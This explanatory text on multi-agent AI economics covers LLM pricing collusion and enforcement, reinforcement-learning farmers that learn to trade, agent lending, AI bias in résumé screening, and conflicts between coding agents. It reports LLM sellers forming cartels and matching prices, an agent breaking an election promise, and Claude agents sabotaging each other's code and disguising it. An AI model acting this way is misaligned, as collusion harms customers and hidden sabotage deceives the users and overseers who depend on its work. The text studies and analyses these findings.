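Telling firms not to specialise might be enough if they do it out of habit, but they may need a penalty if they know that division is profitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in Lin and colleagues' market with reversed costs. Their agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six pairs used one model for both firms, and three combined models from different vendors. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition.

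The first condition had no rules. In the second, each agent's instructions included a notice that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. The notice warned that the authorities might monitor the firms, but it had no consequences.

The third condition replaced the notice with enforcement by a separate program, which followed published rules and did not use a language model. It checked the market for synchronised changes in quantities, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and specialisation. A firm first received a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and eventually a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by making a more even mix of products. Each round, both firms received a message with their own status, their rival's status and advice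 on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect firms to comply if

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from dividing the market

In this market, each firm earns 356 more per round under full division than under competition. The lowest fine is 630, which is 35% of 1,800. This fine should therefore deter a firm from dividing the market if the firm has at least a 56% chance of paying it in each round. At the 100% rate, a 20% chance would be enough.

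The researchers assigned each run a tier from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. They measured concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which runs from 0.5 for two equal firms to 1 for a monopoly. The table shows the average for each pair.

| Pair | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
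|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast / GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall. Scores fell for two copies of Grok but rose for two copies of GPT-5 Mini, and the share of runs in the severe tier fell only from 50% to 44%. With enforcement, that share fell to 5.6%, and scores improved for all six pairs. Mixing vendors had little effect, as in Lee's pricing markets.

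Enforcement relied heavily on penalties that the firms actually paid. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The published rules alone did not keep most firms from violations, so the firms seem to have learned at least partly from being fined.

It is less clear that enforcement reduced collusion rather than specialisation. The program fined firms for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers then scored collusion with the same two measures. Their results show that fines can change the behaviour they target, but the two measures don't measure whether prices were high. A pair that made 80 and 5 units would fall into the severe tier because its coefficient of variation, 0.88, is more than three times the competitive level, even though its customers would pay less than under competition. If enforcement pushed this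 pair back to the competitive quantities, the price would rise from 57.5 to 63.3, and the high-cost firm would make more of the output.

The paper's profit figures don't establish whether the firms colluded. It gives their "profit excess" as 26.63 without rules and 22.13 with enforcement, which would be enormous if it meant profit relative to competition. But the paper seems to compare the profit of an entire run, 79,829 without rules, with the competitive profit of both firms in a single round, 2,889. If the 79,829 covers both firms over 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, they earned only about 55% of the competitive profit, which suggests overproduction. If it is the average for one firm, that firm earned 1,597 a round, between the 1,444 of competition and the 1,800 of full division, which suggests collusion.

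Enforcement also differed from the written ban in more than its penalties. Firms under enforcement received new messages every round, with specific advice to diversify, while the ban repeated the same general text. Some of the improvement may have come from that advice. Testing the same messages without fines would show how much.

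## Learning agents that come to depend on trade

Two firms that divide a market help each other only by not competing. If one went out of business, the other could take over both products and earn more. Agents can also specialise because each needs what the other makes. In this state, called mutual dependence, each agent would do worse if the other stopped producing.

### Farmers who learn to trade

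In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind showed that simulated agents can reach this state by trial and error. Their game, Fruit Market, takes place on a grid of apple trees, banana trees and rings of water. Five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers move around it for 1,000 steps, and each learns to maximise its own reward.

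An Apple Farmer on a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples in one step. On a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. But it gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. A farmer loses 0.25 reward for each tile it walks, and if it has not eaten for 30 steps, it loses 1 per step until it eats.

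An Apple Farmer with two apples can therefore earn 2 by eating them. If it swaps them for the Banana Farmer's two bananas, each farmer earns 16 instead of 2.

To trade, a farmer posts one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas, and other farmers within four tiles can see it. If two nearby farmers each offer at least as much as the other wants, the game swaps their fruit automatically. It gives priority to the most generous offers, but exchanges only the smallest amounts that satisfy both sides. A farmer that offers two apples for one banana may therefore find a partner sooner and still give up only one apple.

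Each swap is an explicit deal, unlike the coordination between pricing programs that can't exchange messages. The farmers' specialisation is tacit, though, because no farmer agrees to grow only apples. A farmer benefits from doing so as long as others bring bananas to trade.

Johanson and colleagues trained 16 separate neural networks, each only on its own experience from about 800,000 rounds of the game. The networks had no built-in information about what an offer was or that the other farmers had goals. They soon learned to grow mostly the fruit they were good at growing, trade it, and eat almost only the other fruit.

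### Prices and merchants

When apple and banana trees were equally common, the farmers settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they swapped three apples for two bananas. The game did not force this response to scarcity, because an Apple Farmer gains from trade even at the worst price available to it. Swapping three apples for one banana earns it 8, while eating the apples earns it 3.

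Prices responded less well to demand. When Johanson and colleagues raised the Banana Farmers' reward for apples as much as fivefold, neither the price of apples nor the number grown increased. They call the overall match with textbook supply and demand a partial success.

In another version, thin walls separated a region rich in apples, a region rich in bananas and a neutral region between them. Farmers could trade across the walls but not pass through them. Apples became cheap on the apple side and expensive on the banana side. When the neutral region had only a quarter of its usual trees, some farmers there became merchants. An Apple Farmer could give two apples for three bananas on the banana side, then give one of those bananas for three apples on the apple side, for a gain of one apple and two bananas.

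The two Apple Farmers that learned this early earned 22% more than the other two in the region. Among the Banana Farmers, merchants earned 32% more than non-merchants. No merchants appeared when the region had at least half its usual trees, probably because the farmers could grow enough fruit to sell.

Merchants rely on trade even more than farmers do. When the neutral region had a tenth of its usual trees, the Apple Farmers that became merchants bought 80% of their apples. The one Apple Farmer that did not become a merchant earned 182 per round, while the merchants earned between 692 and 1,090.

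When thicker walls prevented trade between regions, the farmers' total reward fell, but those who grew the fruit that was rare in their region earned more because no one could bring it in from outside.

### What stops farmers from learning to trade

Farmers hardly traded when the researchers removed the hunger penalty, even though trained farmers almost never incurred it. Johanson and colleagues suggest that without it, farmers learn to eat fruit as soon as they pick it, so they have nothing to give when they try out an offer. The penalty gives them a reason to carry spare fruit, which makes it more likely that two farmers will experiment with offers at the same time and place.

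The agents traded again without the hunger penalty once the researchers also removed the 5% chance of harvesting the other fruit. With that chance, an Apple Farmer that waits at a ripe banana tree earns 16 every 20 steps on average, or 0.8 per step, without walking. To earn as much by eating apples, it would need to reach a new tree about every two steps. It may therefore do well enough alone that it never gathers the apples a Banana Farmer would want.

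When the researchers raised the penalty for walking from 0.25 to 1 per tile, very little trade emerged unless they added a marketplace that always bought and sold fruit at a fixed price. The agents also failed to trade sensibly under several other exchange mechanisms, including simpler ones.

Much of the result therefore depends on the environment. The researchers gave the farmers different skills and tastes, a safe way to swap fruit and a reason to carry it. They note that identical farmers with varied tastes learn much more easily to grow everything themselves, even when trade would pay better. But without being programmed to do so, the agents learned to specialise, to charge more for scarce fruit and, in some cases, to become merchants.

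### Why it pays to trade with a less able partner

Each type of farmer in Fruit Market is better at growing one fruit. Trade can also benefit both agents when one is better at making everything, because of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. The benefit depends on how much of one good each agent gives up to make another.

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each work eight hours a day. In an hour, Ana can grow six apples or four bananas, while Ben can grow one apple or two bananas. Ana grows both faster, but she gives up 1.5 apples for each banana she grows, while Ben gives up only half an apple. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in bananas.

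If Ana and Ben work alone and each split the day equally between apples and bananas, Ana has 24 apples and 16 bananas, and Ben has 4 apples and 8 bananas. If Ben instead grows only bananas and Ana spends 5.5 hours on apples and 2.5 on bananas, Ana can then trade seven apples for seven of Ben's bananas.

| | Ana alone | Ana with trade | Ben alone | Ben with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 24 | 26 | 4 | 7 |
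| Bananas | 16 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Both end up with more of each fruit. At any price between 0.5 and 1.5 apples per banana, both can gain from trade.

If trade stopped, Ana would lose only two apples and a banana, while Ben would lose three of his seven apples. So Ben depends on trade more than Ana does, but neither would be in serious trouble as long as each could still grow both fruits.

### Language-model agents that give each other energy

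The six agents in Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran on GPT or DeepSeek models and started out identical, each with 38 units of energy. Each agent lost 3 units a day and 0.08 for each call to the model, and dropped out when it had no energy left. Correct solutions to the three daily cybersecurity puzzles earned 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could also send messages, hold elections and give one another energy. Their instructions prescribed no social or economic strategy.

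In a world without paid puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but made no transfers. In 12 worlds with paid puzzles, they made 86 transfers, worth about 14% of the energy they earned. Of the 34 transfers to agents with too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. In 18 cases, agents described a transfer as a loan and the recipient sent energy back within a day.

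Zhang and Shang conclude that messages, elections and a way to transfer energy were not enough without production. Their evidence is weak, because they ran only one world without puzzles, and two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers. In addition, the agents in the world without puzzles dropped out because they reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy left, so a gift of energy could not have kept them going.

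A different comparison gives better evidence that agents help when energy matters. In four worlds, the researchers kept the puzzles but let agents continue after running out of energy. Those agents made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where agents still dropped out when they ran out of energy.

The transfers resemble insurance more than trade between specialists, because all the agents could attempt the same work and one with energy to spare could help another through a bad day. The researchers created the shortage and provided a way to make transfers, but the agents decided to give and lend.

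### A specialisation score that generalists can pass

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much more specialisation. Over 30 rounds, 18 agents divide their time among making three goods. Two-thirds belong to one of two families, and each agent has modules that simulate emotion, ethical judgement and social identity. Agents form communities, discuss who should make what, then choose how to spend their own time. The simulation pools each community's output and shares it according to the members' preferences. An agent's welfare depends on whichever good it has least of relative to its preferences, so an agent that makes only one good needs others to supply the rest.

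Ji and colleagues measure specialisation with a "lock-in score", which has a maximum of 1. It reached 0.972 when all agents started with the same skills, and 0.985 when different groups started with different skills. The researchers interpret these scores as evidence of a stable division of labour.

The paper gives two incompatible definitions of the score. Both use *cosine similarity*, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. One definition compares an agent's skill at each good with the time it spends on that good. An agent with equal skills that divides its time equally would score 1, although it has not specialised at all.

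Each round, the simulation also increases an agent's skill in each good by the share of time the agent spends on it. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in each of three goods and always divides its time 50%, 30% and 20% among them. After 30 rounds its skills are 17, 11 and 8, and its score is 0.998. Any agent that repeats the same choices will end up with a high score.

The other definition compares an agent's skills with what it likes to consume. A high score means the agent is good at making what it likes, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to dependence on trade.

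The emotion, ethics and identity modules don't explain the high scores either. Agents without them scored 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the full version. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute stable specialisation mainly to the language models. But the rule that skills grow with practice may also explain much of it.

The welfare figures are better evidence that differences between agents were useful. Every agent's starting skills added up to 6 in both settings, but average welfare in each of the three groups was 7% to 11% higher when the groups had different skills, as one would expect if agents gained from specialising. However, the agents did not have to learn to trade, because the simulation collected and shared everything automatically and no agent could refuse to deliver.

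### Investment and the hold-up problem

In a real market, a partner can refuse to deliver or demand a better price. This is a particular risk for an agent that has invested in something worth less with any other partner. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

Suppose a supplier can spend 70 to adapt its output to one buyer's systems. The adapted output is worth 100 to that buyer but only 20 to anyone else. The investment would create a gain of 30, and the two informally agree on a price of 85, which would give each of them 15.

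Once the supplier has spent the 70, the buyer can reopen negotiations. The supplier would now rather accept any price above 20 than sell elsewhere. If they split the difference between 20 and 100, the supplier gets 60 and loses 10 overall. A supplier that expects this won't invest, and both miss out on the gain.

An enforceable contract would solve the problem. Repeated dealings can help as well. Suppose the supplier could make a similar investment every period but would stop forever if the buyer broke its word. The buyer earns 15 a period by paying the agreed price, or 40 once by paying only 60. The buyer's critical discount factor is therefore

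(40 − 15) ÷ (40 − 0) = 0.625

So partners may need the same threat of retaliation that supports high prices between competitors.

Fruit Market avoids hold-up within a deal because both sides hand over their fruit at the same time. The elections in Zhang and Shang's study lacked this protection. In some of the study's worlds, the winner decided who could work on the puzzles. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, and then assigned the next puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". A vote resembles the supplier's 70 because the voter gives it before the winner delivers and can't take it back.

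### How agents lose abilities that others supply

An agent becomes more dependent on its partner when it can no longer do the partner's job. In 2012, the biologists Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the *Black Queen hypothesis* to explain how this can happen in microbes. The name comes from the card game Hearts, where players usually try to avoid the queen of spades.

One of their examples is *Prochlorococcus*, a very common ocean bacterium. Hydrogen peroxide in seawater can kill it, and it lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks peroxide down. Other microbes nearby destroy peroxide to protect themselves, which also makes the water safer for *Prochlorococcus*.

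According to the hypothesis, a microbe that loses the gene for a protective enzyme saves the resources needed to make it and still benefits from its neighbours' enzymes, so it multiplies faster. More and more microbes lack the gene, until so few producers remain that losing another would be harmful. The last producers are left making the enzyme for the rest. Natural selection acts only on present advantages, so the gene can disappear even if the neighbours may not always be there, and a microbe can't easily get it back.

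This dependence can be one-sided, since *Prochlorococcus* doesn't have to give its protectors anything in return. It becomes mutual when two species lose different abilities and each supplies what the other lacks.

Automated firms could lose abilities in a similar way. A firm that buys all its translations from another firm's agent may stop maintaining its own translation software, because this saves money immediately. In both Fruit Market and the simulation by Ji and colleagues, agents can come to rely on others without losing the ability to produce for themselves. An Apple Farmer's chance of harvesting bananas stays at 5% however long it relies on trade, and the skills in Ji and colleagues' simulation can only grow.

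### When a backup is worth its cost

Unlike a microbe, a firm can decide in advance whether to keep an ability it rarely uses. As protection against a partner's failure, a backup is worth keeping only if

cost of the backup < chance that the partner fails × loss the backup would prevent

Suppose an agent earns 20 a day by trading with a partner. If the partner fails, the agent needs 30 days to find another. During that time it would earn 12 a day with a backup and nothing without one, so the backup would prevent a loss of 12 × 30 = 360. Keeping the backup ready costs 2 a day.

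If the partner has a 1% chance of failing each day, the backup prevents an average loss of 3.6 a day, so it is worth keeping. If the chance is 0.3%, the average falls to 1.08 and the agent does better without the backup. The backup breaks even at about one failure every 180 days.

The rule also leaves out how a backup strengthens an agent's position in negotiations. Without one, the agent might pay its partner almost 20 a day to stay. With one, it earns 18 from trade after paying for the backup and could earn 12 alone, so it would pay at most 6. An agent worried about hold-up may therefore sensibly keep a backup that isn't worthwhile under the rule.

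Giving up the backup makes the agent a more reliable partner. Suppose it could gain an extra 6 on one day by delivering poor work, after which the partner would leave. An agent with a backup would earn 24 that day instead of 18, and then 12 a day. Its critical discount factor is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. An agent without a backup would earn 26 instead of 20, and then nothing, so its critical discount factor is only 6 ÷ 26, or 0.23. (At such low discount factors, the new partner 30 days later barely affects the result.)

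Dependence can therefore reinforce itself. If both partners give up their backups, both have less reason to cheat, so the relationship is less likely to fail. If this reduces the daily chance of failure from 1% to 0.3%, a backup that was worth keeping at the higher rate is no longer worth keeping.

But a partner can also fail for reasons other than cheating, such as a power cut or a software fault. Over the 30 days after such a failure, an agent with a backup earns 360 and one without earns nothing. The customers of the agent without a backup may then lose their supply too, a loss that the agent did not count when it gave up the backup. In an economy of automated firms, the failure could spread much further.

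Learning agents may also give up their backups too soon, because they estimate the chance of failure from experience. If a partner has a 1% chance of failing each day, an agent has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in its first 100 days. If the agent concludes that its partner never fails, it will give up a backup that is worth nearly twice its cost.

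## AI-written applications and AI screening in hiring

In hiring, the two programs work for people with opposing interests, unlike trading partners, who both want the swap to happen. An applicant uses a language model to get an interview, while an employer uses one to pick a few good candidates from a large pool. Each program can still make the other more useful. AI makes applications easier to write, so employers receive more of them and have more reason to screen them automatically. If the screening program rates machine-written text higher, applicants have more reason to use AI. Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026) reports that Dan Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop".

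Researchers have measured the screeners' preference in experiments. The evidence for the rest of the loop comes mostly from surveys and company data, which show trends but not their causes.

### From cheap applications to automated screening

Greenhouse's data cover more than 640 million applications to over 6,000 companies. The average opening attracted 116 applications in 2022 and 244 in 2025, and 65% of candidates use AI at some point in the application process. Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*, also using Greenhouse data, reports that the average candidate sends 239% more applications than when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Services such as LazyApply send tailored applications while the customer sleeps.

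These figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. People also apply for more jobs when work is hard to find, and fewer openings mean more applications for each. Futurism's *If You're a Real Person Looking for a Job* describes a case where the link to AI is clearer. The news site The Markup advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Most answers to its questions followed a nearly identical four-sentence pattern, and some contained the words "ChatGPT says".

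Higher application volume plausibly leads employers to automate screening, but this is an inference. At two minutes each, 116 applications take about four hours to read and 244 take about eight, while a screening program costs roughly the same to set up for either number. Two-thirds of recruiters plan to use more AI for screening calls, according to LinkedIn data cited by Hindustan Times, but nobody has shown that the number of applicants is the reason.

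Screening programs may also have less power than applicants assume. In a study described by Black Enterprise, 23 of 25 US recruiters said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for their content, formatting or design. Many systems rank or score applicants instead, though a low rank can still amount to a rejection if the recruiter reads only the first 50 résumés.

### Models that prefer machine-written text

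In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend one item from each pair, and they received every pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first.

Machine-written descriptions might be better. To check, the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each text. If quality explained the models' choices, people should have chosen similarly. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written version.

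| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough.

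Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran a similar test in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI tools became common. For each résumé, a model wrote a new opening summary from the other sections. The same model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

After the researchers controlled for quality, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The controls included length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The bias is the difference between two choice rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. Eighteen people also judged samples of the summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three models in that test still tended to choose their own summary where the judges preferred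 the applicant's.

These controls may miss a difference in content. In one sample pair, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill at solving problems, while GPT-4o's mentions a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. A recruiter could reasonably prefer the second. Another of the paper's tests addresses this by having the models polish the applicant's wording without adding or removing facts. The regression results then imply a bias of about 49% for GPT-4o, down from 82%, and about 69% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, down from 79%. So the models do seem to favor machine wording, but probably by less than the main figures suggest.

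Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, so it matters whether each model favours only its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues and found that models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can check the figures against the public data.

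The résumé experiment gives mixed evidence on whether models favour their own writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, while DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own. If models preferred the same writing, the loop would be easier to start, because an applicant could benefit from any good model without knowing which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model picked four finalists from ten summaries, five written by people and five by the model itself. Applicants whose summaries the model wrote were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. This advantage depends on other applicants not using AI, because the shortlist has only four places however many applicants use it. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither involved a real employer.

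### How human readers respond to cheap letters

The best field data come from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers choose workers based on their written proposals and price bids. People make these choices, so the data show how AI writing affects hiring when the reader is human.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a language model to score how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job description. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Economists call this a *costly signal*, which works because the effort is easier for good workers than for weak ones.

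After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job, so employers were right to give it less weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same marketplace around April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work, rose by 22%. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's own chance of a reply by 5.2%, but this estimate did not hold up well in further tests.

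Other work also suggests that people give little reward for AI writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but don't increase interview invitations. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

Applicants may therefore benefit from AI writing only if a program reads the applications, or at least decides which ones people read. Even then they might not benefit, because an employer could have its program ignore letters and rank applicants by work history, much as employers on Freelancer.com shifted their attention to reputation.

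### Two stable states and a tipping point

A small example shows how the loop could keep applicants and employers from changing their approach. Applicants either write their applications themselves or use AI, and employers either read the applications themselves or screen them with AI. The payoffs are illustrative and account for the time each side spends. The applicant's payoff is listed first.

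| | Employer reads | Employer screens with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant writes by hand | 10, 10 | 6, 8 |
| Applicant uses AI | 7, 2 | 8, 5 |

AI writing and AI screening are strategic complements here, meaning that each is more beneficial when the other is more common. Using AI lowers an applicant's payoff by 3 if a person reads the application but raises it by 2 if a program does. AI screening lowers an employer's payoff by 2 if applicants write without AI but raises it by 3 if they use it. There are two stable states, one where both sides automate and one where neither does, because in both states anyone who switches alone loses.

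In a market with many applicants and employers, the better choice depends on what share of the other side uses AI. If a share q of employers screens with AI, an applicant earns 10 − 4q on average by writing by hand and 7 + q by using AI. These are equal at q = 0.6, so applicants do better with AI when more than 60% of employers screen with it. If a share p of applicants uses AI, an employer earns 10 − 8p on average by reading applications and 8 − 3p by screening with AI. These are equal at p = 0.4, so employers do better by screening with AI when more than 40% of applicants use it.

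The tipping point is 40% of applicants and 60% of employers having automated. If both shares are above these thresholds, automation spreads until it is universal, and if both are below, it dies out. If only one side is above its threshold, the outcome depends on how fast each side adjusts. Suppose a tenth of those who would gain by switching do so each month.

| Start: applicants / employers automated | Later | Where the market ends |
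|---|---|---|
| 80% / 30% | 43% / 63% after six months | Both sides automated |
| 60% / 30% | 39% / 54% after four months | Neither side automated |

In the top row, applicants have adopted AI too early to benefit from it and start to give it up. But employers automate in response and pass 60% before applicants fall below 40%. A sudden rush by applicants is plausible because, as Robert Newry of the testing firm Arctic Shores told Hindustan Times, job seekers can adopt a new tool without asking their boss or IT department, or worrying about anti-discrimination law.

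The example has a stable state without automation only because AI-written applications do worse with human readers, by enough to outweigh the time applicants save. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing, and that access to the tool did not reduce replies. If applicants prefer to use AI whether a human or an AI reads their applications, there is no tipping point, and the market automates from any starting point.

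The automated state is also only partly tacit coordination. Each side's automation makes the other's more worthwhile without any agreement, but the two sides earn 8 and 5 instead of 10 and 10, and neither can get out of this arrangement alone.

### Who bears the cost

In the automated state, an applicant who goes back to writing by hand earns 6 instead of 8, and an employer who goes back to reading earns 2 instead of 5. The Markup instead took its advertisement off the job boards after a day and relied on internal outreach and word of mouth. According to Futurism, this greatly reduced the number of fake applicants, and the site found an engineer. But it reached fewer people, and genuine candidates without the right contacts would not have heard about the job.

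Able applicants probably lose most when letters stop being informative. When Galdin and Silbert simulated their marketplace without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they do badly when employers have little besides price to go on. Workers' overall gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers' gains rose by less than 1% because they paid lower wages.

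These are estimates from a model. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the letter tool arrived. The simulation also leaves out the cost of handling extra applications, which hurts employers in the example. If that cost is small, employers have little reason to fix the problem.

Other applicants lose for different reasons. Newcomers have no work history to show when employers stop trusting letters. People without access to a good model face what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax", the price of the AI help they need to compete. Recruiters also turn away some genuine applicants they mistake for AI. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted doing so.

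### What would undo the loop

Employers could reduce the screener's bias. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 61% and LLaMA 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Having two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced the bias to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for LLaMA 3.3.

Part of the improvement from voting may come from making the choice more random, which doesn't help an employer find good candidates. The small models had almost no preference between the two kinds of summary, and two voters who flipped coins would be enough to halve the main model's bias, to 41% for GPT-4o.

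A partial correction may also be too weak to undo the loop. Suppose it raises applicants' payoff for writing by hand from 6 to 7 when the employer screens with AI. Applicants then gain from using AI only if more than 75% of employers screen with it, up from 60%. The loop is harder to start, but if every employer already screens with AI, applicants still earn more by using it (8) than by writing by hand (7). If the correction raises the payoff to 9, writing by hand is better whatever employers do. Applicants would go back to it, and employers would then do better by reading applications themselves.

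Employers and job platforms can also limit how many applications each person sends. OpenAI accepts at most five from one person in six months, according to Hindustan Times, and Freelancer.com limits free members to six bids a month. If a cap raised an employer's payoff for reading AI-written applications from 2 to 6, the employer would do better by reading than by screening, even if every applicant used AI. But a cap mainly shows which jobs an applicant wants most. It does little to separate strong applicants from weak ones, because both can use all the applications they are allowed.

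To replace the cover letter, employers need a signal that is harder for weak applicants to produce than for strong ones. Newry suggests visual puzzles and other tasks that applicants can't paste into a chatbot, though these work only as long as AI can't solve them. Effort on the letter may still matter. Cui and colleagues compared AI-written letters from the same worker and found that an additional standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate.

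*Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes applicants who rewrite their CVs to get past AI screening, which strengthens the loop. But young job seekers in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) weaken it by rewriting theirs to avoid sounding like AI.

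## Agents built on one model: matched prices and a conflict over one codebase

Language models from different companies share some preferences, such as favoring machine-written product descriptions. Copies of one model share far more, because they have the same training and tend to respond to a situation in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company put several agents into the same market or software project. The agents in the market soon charged the same prices, while those on the software project sabotaged one another.

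### Prices that match to the penny

The pricing game had three to eight agents as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board that listed everyone's prices.

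The agents had formed a cartel when they could exchange messages. Without messages, they could coordinate only tacitly. The board made this easier because every seller could see an undercut and retaliate, and a price already on the board was an obvious focal point.

Matching prices don't prove collusion. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, competition also pushes all sellers to the same price, the wholesale price. If the wholesale price is 10, three sellers who all charge 10 are competing, while three who all charge 15 are probably colluding. Anthropic calls the result collusion but gives no price levels, profits or number of runs, so the result can't be compared with the collusion indices from other experiments. It also doesn't report small and large groups separately, although collusion should be harder to sustain with eight sellers than with three.

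### Three agents and three languages

In the other experiment, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic observed each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

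An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended by force or never settled.

The 98% includes some episodes in which one Mythos 5 agent first won by force, then undid this and agreed to a truce. In many successful truces, the agents removed their harmful code, apologised in notes they left in the project, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. The agents needed messages to do this, so the truces were explicit agreements rather than tacit coordination.

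### Why the agents could share a price but not a program

All the sellers can profit from the same high price, but the coding agents want different languages, and their shared program can end up in only one. Suppose a working program is worth 10 to an agent if it is in that agent's language and 4 if it is in another. If the agents keep fighting over the language, the program keeps breaking and is worth nothing to any of them.

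| Final language | Rust agent | Go agent | TypeScript agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Go | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| TypeScript | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| No settlement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents prefer any settlement to none, but each ranks a different one first. Each settlement is a Nash equilibrium. For example, once the other two agents have accepted Rust, the Go agent's payoff would drop from 4 to 0 if it kept fighting.

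An agent that takes its instructions literally has less reason to settle. If it cares only about the language it was told to use, a working program in another language is worth no more to it than an endless fight, so it should fight on if it has any chance of winning. Most users would rather have a working program in the wrong language than a broken one, so an agent that takes this into account has something to gain from a truce.

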